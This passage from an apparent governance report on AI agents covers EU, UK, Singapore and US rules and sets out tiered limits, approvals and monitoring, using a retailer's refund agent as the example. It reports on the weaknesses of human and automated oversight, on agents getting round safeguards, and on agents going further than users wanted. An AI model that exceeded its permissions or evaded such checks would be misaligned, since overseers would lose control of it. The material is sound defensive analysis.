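These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, moved them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties were delayed so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first. Systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes their design. An agent may not stay exempt for long, since its seller could replace the model or add tools several times a year.

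The start date for the Act's disclosure duties didn't change. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The retailer has this duty for the refund agent and meets it with the notice at the start of each conversation. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a way that software can detect. For systems already on the market before August, that duty took effect on 2 December. The retailer should ask the model's developer whether the text of the agent's emails already carries such a mark.

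The last set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models, like the one the refund agent runs on. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The retailer has none of these duties as long as it only writes instructions and connects tools. It could take some on by retraining the model, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

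| Part of the Act | Applies from | Refund agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | No banned use | Emotion scoring must stay off |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Duties fall on the model's developer | Duties fall on the model's developer |
| Disclosure to people | 2 August 2026 | The retailer must give notice | Applies if it talks to candidates |
| Two new bans, and marking of output by older systems | 2 December 2026 | Bans don't apply; check the marking | Bans don't apply; the seller checks the marking |
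| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Not on the list | High-risk |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys | 2 August 2028 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

### Agents that can be put to any use

Both agents have a fixed purpose, so they are fairly easy to classify. Suppose the retailer also buys a general office agent that can work with any file or website an employee can open. The seller describes it as a tool for everyday office tasks. A manager then gives it a folder of 60 job applications and asks for the best five.

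The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A deployer that changes this purpose so that the system becomes high-risk also becomes its legal provider. From December 2027 the manager's request could therefore give the retailer the same duties as a company that makes hiring software. It would need a risk management system, technical documentation, an assessment against the Act and an entry in an EU database, even though it can't inspect how the product works.

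The original seller normally has to cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs, unless the seller clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. Sellers therefore have a good reason to put that exclusion in their terms, which would leave the retailer with a provider's duties but without the information needed to meet them.

The answer changes if the seller advertised the agent for "any task, including recruitment". Hiring is then part of the intended purpose, and the seller would struggle to deny that it is the provider of a high-risk system. The law is less clear between these cases. A single request might change a system's purpose, but a team that ranks every applicant this way for six months has almost certainly changed it.

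The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting the seller's intended purposes in writing, keeping job applications where the office agent can't open them, and using a hiring product whose seller accepts the provider's role. A staff policy against ranking candidates would help, but a manager in a hurry may forget it.

Opinions differ on whether the Act suits agents. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, treats it as settled that the Act applies to agents, although the Act has no rules specific to them. The council adds that the Act's division of duties can help identify each company's role. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the Act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agents in finance.

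A deeper objection is that the Act relies on someone fixing a system's purpose before it goes on sale, while the user of a general agent picks a new purpose with every request. This is a version of Engin and Hand's complaint about fixed tiers. It is a strong objection to how the Act treats the office agent, but a weak one for the refund and hiring agents, whose purposes are stable. Most agents a company builds for itself probably have stable purposes too, so the main concern is general assistants that staff can use for any task.

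### Data protection law

The high-risk duties have been delayed, but data protection law already applies to the hiring agent. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the hiring agent rejected every Irish applicant below twentieth place and no one read their applications, the retailer could be in breach now.

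Having a manager click "confirm" may not fix this. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court held that a person's credit score, calculated by a German company for lenders, can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. CIANum concludes that human involvement has to be real and able to influence the outcome, and that a purely formal sign-off isn't enough. As with the clerk's approvals of £350 refunds, the retailer could track how often the manager changes the agent's shortlist and how long each review takes.

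It is less clear how Article 22 applies to refunds. Losing £35 is much less serious than losing a job, but if consumer law entitles the customer to the money, a refusal arguably has a legal effect. The retailer already lets customers take a dispute to someone who can reverse the decision. That is a sensible precaution whether or not Article 22 applies, but if it does, the retailer still needs one of the three permitted grounds.

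UK law has diverged from EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate significant decisions more freely, provided that they tell people, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The retailer could therefore need one design for applicants in Leeds and a stricter one for applicants in Dublin. Using the stricter design for everyone takes more staff time but avoids having to work out which law covers each applicant.

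CIANum's note, available on the website of the French data protection regulator CNIL, also covers the GDPR's other principles, each of which an agent can make harder to follow. A company has to collect data for a stated purpose, but an agent may consult another source on its own. The company can keep data only as long as necessary, but copies can spread across the memories of several agents. A person who asks for a correction may not be able to find out which agent holds the mistake.

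The retailer deletes customers' messages after 90 days, but the refund agent may have copied details from them into its memory or into ticket notes, which the returns agent reads. Unless the retailer deletes those copies too, personal data may remain after the 90-day limit. CIANum recommends giving each agent its own isolated memory, with entries that expire automatically. It also recommends recording the data, agents and outside services used in each task. This record makes errors easier to trace, but it should hold references to personal data rather than the data itself, so that it doesn't become another copy.

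The note is non-binding advice. According to the note, the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are expected to publish joint guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* reports that Spain's data protection authority had already published guidance on agents on 18 February.

Testing whether an agent treats applicants equally can raise a data protection problem, because the company may need sensitive data about real applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for some processing of this kind. The paired tests on invented claims largely avoid the problem because they involve no real customers.

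The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced on 8 October 2026 that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The changes mostly concern model training. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

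The ICO opened a call for evidence the same day, and it closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document on six themes: data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO sets out what it currently expects and what it wants to learn. In January it had been more tentative, warning in *Next steps* that its report on agents was early-stage thinking and not guidance.

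The October document isn't binding either, but the answers to its questions will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The retailer can use the questions as an early checklist. They cover tamper-evident logs, six-part agent identifiers and session isolation, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). Session isolation means that data from one conversation can't leak into another. A tester can check it by giving the refund agent an invented address as one customer, then asking for that address as another.

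### What regulators do in UK finance

Besides publishing rules, a regulator can decide who may offer a service, guide companies, inspect them, collect incident reports and penalise breaches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, does all of these. Its work on agents is a useful example because agents that handle money already fall within its remit.

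Suppose a bank buys the refund agent's software to settle customers' disputed card payments. The regulator, the FCA, published its expectations for such agents on 24 November 2026 in a web page titled *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) gives the fullest press account in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.

A business needs the FCA's permission for activities such as payment services, financial advice and credit broking, which means introducing borrowers to lenders. Albu reports that this applies even if the business calls itself a technology provider. The bank already has permission. The retailer normally needs none to refund its own customers, but it might if the refund agent began offering them loans. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that adding a function after launch can turn a product into one that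 requires permission. Whenever the retailer gives the agent a new tool, it should therefore check whether it now needs permission, as well as rechecking the agent's risk tier.

The authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent, even if another company built it. The FCA expects the firm to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The bank must also meet the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial aims. An agent that wrongly refused 8% of genuine disputes would be hard to defend under this duty, even if it explained every refusal to the customer.

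The page also covers customers who send their own agents. The bank has to work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept the agent's payment instructions at all. Business Quarter reports that, in separate advice, the FCA tells consumers they can keep control by approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. The retailer uses the same two controls for refunds above and below £200. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) also reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits.

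The FCA also gives guidance in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement published on 19 October and updated on 1 December. Its examples come from supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test systems before and during launch. The guidance stresses consumer outcomes and resilience, according to *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026). It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The bank could test its own reliance by switching off the rented model for an hour and checking whether staff can still settle urgent disputes.

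Examples like these help a firm more than a general duty does, because the firm can compare its own arrangements with them. But following them doesn't protect the firm the way complying with a precise rule might. A bank could copy every good example and still breach the Consumer Duty if its customers came to harm.

For incident reporting, the FCA relies partly on a general principle that firms must tell it anything it would reasonably expect to know. A bank that discovered its agent had wrongly rejected thousands of disputes would have to report this without waiting to be asked. Once the high-risk duties in the EU's Act apply, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The refund agent falls outside both schemes, although a leak of its customers' data could still require a report to the ICO.

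The FCA can fine firms and restrict what they do, and it says it will use its powers against businesses that offer regulated services without permission. So far, its public work on agents has been mainly guidance and testing.

### The Mills Review and the charge of "wait-and-see"

Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. The FCA launched the Mills Review that January and published it in July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents the MPs' criticism as background to the review.

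The FCA's *The Mills Review* looks at how AI could change financial services for ordinary consumers, and argues in its foreword that the question is no longer whether to allow AI but whom it will serve. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, reads much of the review as preparation for a change from AI that assists customers to AI that acts for them. Consumer demand seems strongest where decisions are complex or high-stakes, such as in debt, pensions and investments, where mistakes can also do lasting harm.

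The Mills Review makes seven recommendations. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the boundary of regulation within three to six months, so by January 2027. The Consumer Duty and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable will stay as they are. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* explains that the boundary review will consider, among other issues, whether some AI services have come to resemble regulated advice. An assistant that compares pensions gives information, but one that uses a customer's salary and age to recommend a particular pension is close to giving advice.

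By December 2026, the MPs' charge is only partly fair. The FCA has since published the review, the examples and the November page, so it isn't simply waiting. But it still says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks, which is the policy the MPs objected to. Its recent publications explain how existing duties apply to agents and add few new ones. Whether that is enough depends on whether firms can work out what those duties require before customers are harmed.

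Industry and government mostly defend the policy. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued that premature rules would slow useful products and that regulators should first understand the technology. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, so it isn't neutral. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours existing duties over a special regime for AI, but it accepts that regulators' support is inconsistent and hard to find. This weakens a system that depends on guidance, especially for small firms that can't afford lawyers to interpret it.

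### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced most of their 2011 guidance on model risk, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because the technology is new and changing rapidly, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

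SR 26-2 therefore excludes agents, but this doesn't free banks from supervision. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is voluntary even for ordinary models, so the exclusion matters less than it might appear to. A bank doesn't face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

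The exclusion also covers only the agent. A conventional credit-scoring model stays within the scope of SR 26-2 even when a lending agent calls it as a tool.

A bank could reasonably apply much of the guidance to its agents anyway. The agencies recommend keeping an inventory of models, validating each one before use, having independent experts challenge it and monitoring how it performs. They also recommend validating products from outside suppliers. Narayanan and Nagaraj's connected register adapts the inventory to agents. Validation is harder to apply to them. A bank can compare credit scores with which loans later went unpaid, but an agent's work has no single figure to check and may follow different steps each time.

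Commentators disagree about whether the agencies should have left this to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out the hardest problems themselves, while its *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says banks still have to act. Both are right, but a bank that acts now risks building controls that later guidance contradicts. More specific guidance may follow, since the agencies plan to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

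### Four approaches compared

| | Main approach to agents | What is compulsory | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A statute that sorts AI systems by use | The Act's duties, as well as data protection and consumer law | Must tell customers that they are dealing with AI |
| UK | Existing duties, explained by each regulator | Data protection, consumer law and rules for particular sectors | Answers mainly to the ICO and consumer authorities |
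| Singapore | Voluntary guidance written for agents | Nothing in the guidance; ordinary law still applies | Can follow IMDA's four parts by choice |
| US | State laws and voluntary federal standards | Varies by state and sector | Needs a check for each state where it has customers |

Under the EU's approach, a company can see its duties before it builds anything, and a rejected job candidate can point to a specific obligation. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned in the preceding months that the main duties would be delayed by 16 months, and those that had put the work off lost nothing. The Act's list of uses also has to be amended whenever a new danger appears that it doesn't cover, and its provider rules can put heavy duties on a company because of instructions one manager typed into an AI system.

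Britain can respond faster because its regulators can explain how an existing duty applies without a new statute. The Star reported that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trying out agents that deal with customers, partly because of the FCA's approach. This shows that the approach encourages trials, but not that it protects customers. A firm also may not learn exactly what a duty requires until a regulator decides that the firm has breached it. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which describes a March 2026 paper by four UK regulators, including the FCA and the ICO, notes that one agent can trigger data protection, competition, finance and online safety law at once. According to Financial Institutions News, the four agree that existing law covers agents, but this doesn't settle which regulator a company should contact first.

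Singapore's framework has the most practical detail on agents, and IMDA revised it within four months of launch, faster than any legislature is likely to revise a law. Because the framework is voluntary, the firms that follow it are probably the more careful ones, so it may have the least effect at the firms where the risk is greatest.

In the US, states can try different rules and learn from each other, while NIST's standards give companies a shared technical vocabulary, so states don't have to write their own. But a company that sells nationwide has to keep up with many legislatures, and the rules can change before it benefits from complying, as happened in Colorado. In SR 26-2, federal agencies left the subject for later.

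Settling the argument would require comparing how often agents harm people under each system, and that evidence is missing. For a company that handles money or personal data, the EU's clarity about duties seems worth having despite the delays, but only for agents with a stable purpose. For general agents, guidance that a regulator can revise in months is probably better for now, as long as someone enforces the duties behind it.

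The FCA's boundary review, the ICO's statutory code and the EU's joint guidelines could each put the retailer's legal entry out of date, even if the agent stays the same. The retailer should name someone to check them every three months, and repeat the whole legal check before an agent gets a new use or serves a new country.

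## Setting limits, approvals and monitoring for each tier

Once the retailer has given an agent a tier and checked its legal duties, it has to choose the agent's controls. These can limit what the agent does, make it wait for a person's approval, or help staff notice a fault and stop the agent. In a large 2026 experiment, approvers missed most of the dangerous requests they saw, even though human approval is the control people tend to think of first.

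### What each tier requires

At the retailer, a low-tier agent summarises internal meetings, the refund agent is in the middle tier, and a new agent that pays suppliers' invoices of up to £50,000 is in the high tier. The new agent scores 34.4 (3 × 10 + 0.4 × 11), above the cut-off of 28.5. The controls below are illustrative. IMDA recommends most of them but leaves each organisation to match them to its own tiers.

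| | Low: meeting summaries | Middle: refunds | High: supplier payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: tests | Try a few dozen ordinary tasks | Run 3,000 test claims and a paired fairness test; attempt every forbidden action | Do the same kinds of test, with testers from outside the team |
| Before launch: rollout | Release to all staff at once | Start with 5% of claims, then 25%, then all | Compare with staff decisions before allowing any payment, then start with small invoices |
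| In use: limits | Give only the data and tools the task needs | Add limits per payment, hour and day | Add a ceiling and a supplier list for each payment run |
| In use: approval | None | Approve refunds above £200 and unusual claims | Approve every payment before it leaves |
| In use: monitoring | Keep logs | Send automatic alerts; check a daily sample | Pause the agent on any serious alert; keep someone on duty while it runs |
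| In use: stopping | The owner can switch it off | Any refunds supervisor can stop payments | The stop also covers sub-agents and cancels all credentials |
| At review | Check the entry once a year | Test limits, approvers and the stop every three months | Do so every month, with a reviewer from outside the team |

A bad meeting summary goes to colleagues who were there and can correct it. The refund agent needs more controls because its mistakes reach customers, the money is hard to recover, and few people report a refund they weren't owed. The retailer therefore needs payment limits that hold whatever the model does, and checks on refunds that nobody has complained about. The retailer can still tolerate some errors, since one wrong refund costs at most £200.

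One wrong invoice payment could cost as much as 250 wrong refunds at the limit, so the supplier agent's controls have to catch it before the money leaves, not in a sample the next day. Outside testers are worth their cost here because an agent's builders tend to test for failures they have already thought of and usually want to launch.

### Limits that software enforces

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. The surrounding software should enforce these limits wherever it can. IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review for limits that can exist only as instructions, such as a ban on rude replies.

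The £200 limit on each refund still lets the agent pay out £400,000 a day. Suppose genuine refunds average £40, or £80,000 a day. A daily cap of £100,000 would cut the worst possible loss by three-quarters without affecting an ordinary day, and an hourly cap of £10,000 would reduce it further if staff noticed a fault quickly. Caps can block genuine claims, such as when customers return Christmas presents in January. Once a cap is reached, further claims should go to clerks, and the owner should ask for a higher cap before a busy period.

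Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. If the payment software blocks a second attempt on an order until someone confirms what happened to the first, a time-out can't cause a double payment. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company with a case study in IMDA's framework, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Its software ends the task if the agent's answer fails the quality checks three times.

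In another of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a new limit for every payroll run. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total, which is the base salary bill plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. The hardware also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, so the agent can't leak them. The retailer could have a finance manager set a similar ceiling for each run of supplier payments. But a ceiling on the total wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong supplier, so the manager would also have to list how much each supplier is owed.

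A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside it. IMDA recommends such environments for high-risk work such as running code. The refund agent has to pay real customers, so it can use a sandbox only for testing.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible, but the agent that answers outsiders' questions has a separate memory containing only selected information. Staff also vet outsiders' messages before that agent receives them, though the company expects to stop doing this as the agent improves. For the retailer, vetting every message would take up much of the time the refund agent saves, but keeping staff records and supplier contracts out of the agent's reach would take very little effort.

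Other companies limit their agents' autonomy. At the private banking subsidiary of OCBC, a Singapore bank, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. Each agent does a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a fixed workflow calls it. Staff make all the decisions. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, with a light process for the lowest and an impact assessment for those in the middle. It does not yet allow the highest levels, and is first building software that enforces its policies while the agents run. None of these case studies reports error rates before and after the company set its limits.

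### Choosing where a person must approve

IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others that a user chooses. The £200 threshold covers high-stakes refunds. Irreversibility is a less useful test for the refund agent, because every payment is hard to reverse and clerks would have to approve them all. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models. The figure is approximate because an AI model classified the actions, but it suggests that many organisations could have a person approve every irreversible action.

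An unusual action might be a fifth claim from one address in a month, or a refund far above the product's normal price. A user-set checkpoint could let a customer require the retailer to contact her before it sends a refund to a card other than the one she used.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, combines several kinds of checkpoint. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Users can permanently approve a type of system command, but they must approve again if a later command looks suspicious. This repeat check is useful because permanent approvals tend to accumulate. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written rules that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in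 Claude Code* (2026).

A checkpoint also has to show the approver the cases where mistakes are likely. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to expect errors on candidates with unconventional careers. If the retailer's hiring manager saw only the agent's top 20 candidates, she would miss a good one ranked 35th. Her approval screen should include a few applications the agent ranked low.

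IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that include the risk, instead of long logs. For a £350 refund, the request might show that the customer wants her money back for a cracked coffee machine delivered 12 days ago, and that the policy allows 30 days. It should also include any facts against paying, such as two other claims in the past 60 days, and note that the retailer probably couldn't recover the money.

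These facts should come straight from the order records, not from the agent's summary, because a persuasive explanation can make an approver less careful. Several of the studies in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that explanations led people to trust algorithms' recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

IMDA suggests that approvers give a simple yes or no for straightforward actions, have the chance to edit complex plans, and give a written reason for high-risk decisions. The clerk could also decide on the claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions, though it takes longer. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action by default and leave the claim in the queue.

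### What approvers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Green reports that studies have found both kinds of error among experts as well as novices, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

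To test human approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

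Adding the testers to the automated check would barely have helped, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and a system command is harder to judge than a claim about a kettle. The retailer's clerks might therefore catch more than 13.6% of wrong refunds, but the retailer has no good reason to assume that they would catch most of them.

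In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference suggests that people think harder when a request covers a whole piece of work, though they may simply disagree with plans more often than with single commands.

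Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and watch the agent more instead. This may suit a programmer watching one agent, but no one at the retailer can watch 2,000 refunds a day.

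According to Anthropic, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a similar check on refunds would stop about eight valid ones a day, which clerks could easily review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

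### How to tell whether approval works

IMDA also recommends tracking how often approvers overrule the agent and how long they take. This takes little effort, but the figures are hard to interpret. A clerk may approve 99% of claims because she isn't reading them or because 99% are valid. Frequent overruling doesn't prove good judgement either. Green describes evidence that US judges often overruled risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants recommended for release, and more often when the defendant was Black.

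The EU AI Act recognises part of this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, explains that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, but divides responsibility for reducing that bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough if training doesn't remove the bias.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to test human oversight, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The approval step in Anthropic's study could have passed a checklist, since every tester had a clear prompt and could refuse.

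The retailer can measure how often clerks catch invalid claims by planting 50 among their normal work every three months, with the payment software set to block them even if a clerk approves them. If clerks catch 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The retailer should tell clerks about the tests but not when they will happen, and use the results to fix the approval process before blaming anyone.

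### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it. He argues that, beyond the problem of people missing errors, such policies can do harm by reassuring the public about systems that are too unreliable to use, and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

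One of Green's examples is a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, and the department disciplined the detective, yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective because they chose to put such a system into use.

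The retailer could make the same mistake. If the refund agent wrongly paid one claim in five, adding a clerk's approval might let managers launch it anyway and then blame the clerk for the losses. An agent should therefore pass its own tests before the retailer counts on anyone to catch its errors.

Green leaves open whether better design can help, and cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overruled many of its errors. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Approval is more promising for refunds than for risk scores because a clerk can check whether the courier delivered a kettle six days ago, but it helps only if the clerk does check.

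Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to put that case to public review. He doesn't propose removing people, so the objection that this could make matters worse doesn't apply to his proposal. A company has no equivalent of a public vote, but it can require the same evidence before launch. Some of his objections would apply even if oversight were perfect, because a clerk who catches every error still can't make an unjust refund policy fair.

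### How many refunds to check

Suppose 20 of the retailer's 2,000 refunds each day are wrong. Its clerks could check every refund briefly, or use software to pick out the riskiest 100 and check those properly. The figures below for errors, checking times and catch rates are all assumptions.

| | Check all 2,000 | Check the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per refund | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Total staff time | 33 hours | 5 hours |
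| Wrong refunds in the group | 20 | 10 |
| Share that clerks catch | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong refunds stopped | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong refunds stopped per hour | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Checking the riskiest 100 stops two fewer errors but takes less than a sixth of the time. It may also save more money. If the ten wrong refunds among the riskiest 100 average £150 and the other ten average £20, the selective check saves £1,200 (8 × £150). The full check saves £850 (5 × £150 + 5 × £20), assuming that clerks catch half of each group.

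The result depends most on the assumed number of errors among the riskiest 100 refunds. If the software chose no better than chance, those 100 would contain one error a day on average, and the clerks would stop 0.8. If they contained all 20, the clerks would stop 16. By comparison, lowering the clerks' catch rate from 80% to 50% would change the result to 5, and raising it to 90% would change it to 9. The selective check stops more errors than the full one only if the riskiest 100 contain at least 13 of the 20, but it stops more per hour as long as they contain at least two.

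The 50% catch rate for checking everything is also doubtful. If clerks did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop fewer than three errors in 33 hours. The selective check would then stop more errors in total if the riskiest 100 claims contained at least four errors. Clerks might also stay more alert if one claim in ten were wrong instead of one in a hundred.

The retailer can test the main assumption by auditing refunds that the software didn't select. Suppose staff check 50 of these at random each day for 30 days and catch 80% of the errors in them. They should find about six errors in total if the riskiest 100 refunds contain half the errors, and about twelve if the software's choice is no better than chance. The audit takes two and a half hours a day. It also finds kinds of error that the selective check misses because nobody thought to treat them as risky.

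### Rollout, alerts and stopping

A gradual rollout limits the damage an agent can do while the retailer gathers these figures. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, it at first restricted them to its own staff and lower-risk systems. It also barred connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its safeguards before it began extending access to other agencies and later to contractors.

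If the refund agent starts with 5% of claims, clerks can check all 100 of its daily refunds in five hours. After ten days at the assumed error rate, they would have seen about ten errors, enough to suggest which kinds of claims are risky. The retailer should set the conditions for increasing the agent's share before it starts, because managers can easily be tempted to skip a stage after two weeks with few problems.

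After the rollout, software has to do most of the monitoring. IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access, repeated failed tool calls and unusual patterns of behaviour, with a response chosen in advance for each. At the retailer, a small rise in refunds for one product could wait for the next morning's review. An unapproved payment request above £200 should trigger an immediate alert to the owner, even though the payment software has blocked it, because it shows that the agent isn't following its instructions. The agent's payments should also stop if its log stops recording.

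Too many alerts cause the same fatigue as too many approvals. If staff dismiss nine in ten alerts as harmless, the retailer should change the thresholds before staff start ignoring the alerts that matter.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions. At the retailer, a supervisor can cancel the agent's payment credentials so that the payment system rejects its requests. Clerks then have to handle the claims, which would take 167 hours a day at five minutes each. The retailer therefore has to decide beforehand which claims can wait, or staff may hesitate to stop the agent. A practice stop every three months shows whether the procedure works and how long it takes.

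### Evidence for varying controls with risk

Most advice to match controls to risk rests on common sense, but one company has measured the results of doing so in a live system. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes this system, AgentRunner, which runs agents for chains of shops and similar businesses. In its light mode, one agent plans the work, and a software gateway checks permissions before carrying it out. The standard mode adds a second agent that reviews the plan before the gateway carries it out. The full mode adds a third agent that checks the result and a fourth that tries to repair failures. The gateway can also hold a risky action until a person confirms it.

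They compared this arrangement with alternatives on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks.

| | Tasks completed | High-risk errors without review | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added controls | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 seconds | $0.042 |
| Full controls on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 seconds | $0.098 |
| Controls that vary with risk | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 seconds | $0.041 |

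Varying the controls cost less than half as much as full controls, with about the same rate of unreviewed errors. Agents also completed fewer tasks under full controls, which Pan and Hou attribute to time-outs and needless interruptions on simple work. When they removed the agent that reviews plans, the rate of unreviewed errors rose from 0.5% to 6.3%.

These results support matching controls to risk, but Pan and Hou tested their own system on a single platform, and the reviewers were mostly AI agents. They measured errors by counting risky actions that escaped review, not harm to customers. The difference between 0.5% and 0.6% is too small to show that either arrangement is safer.

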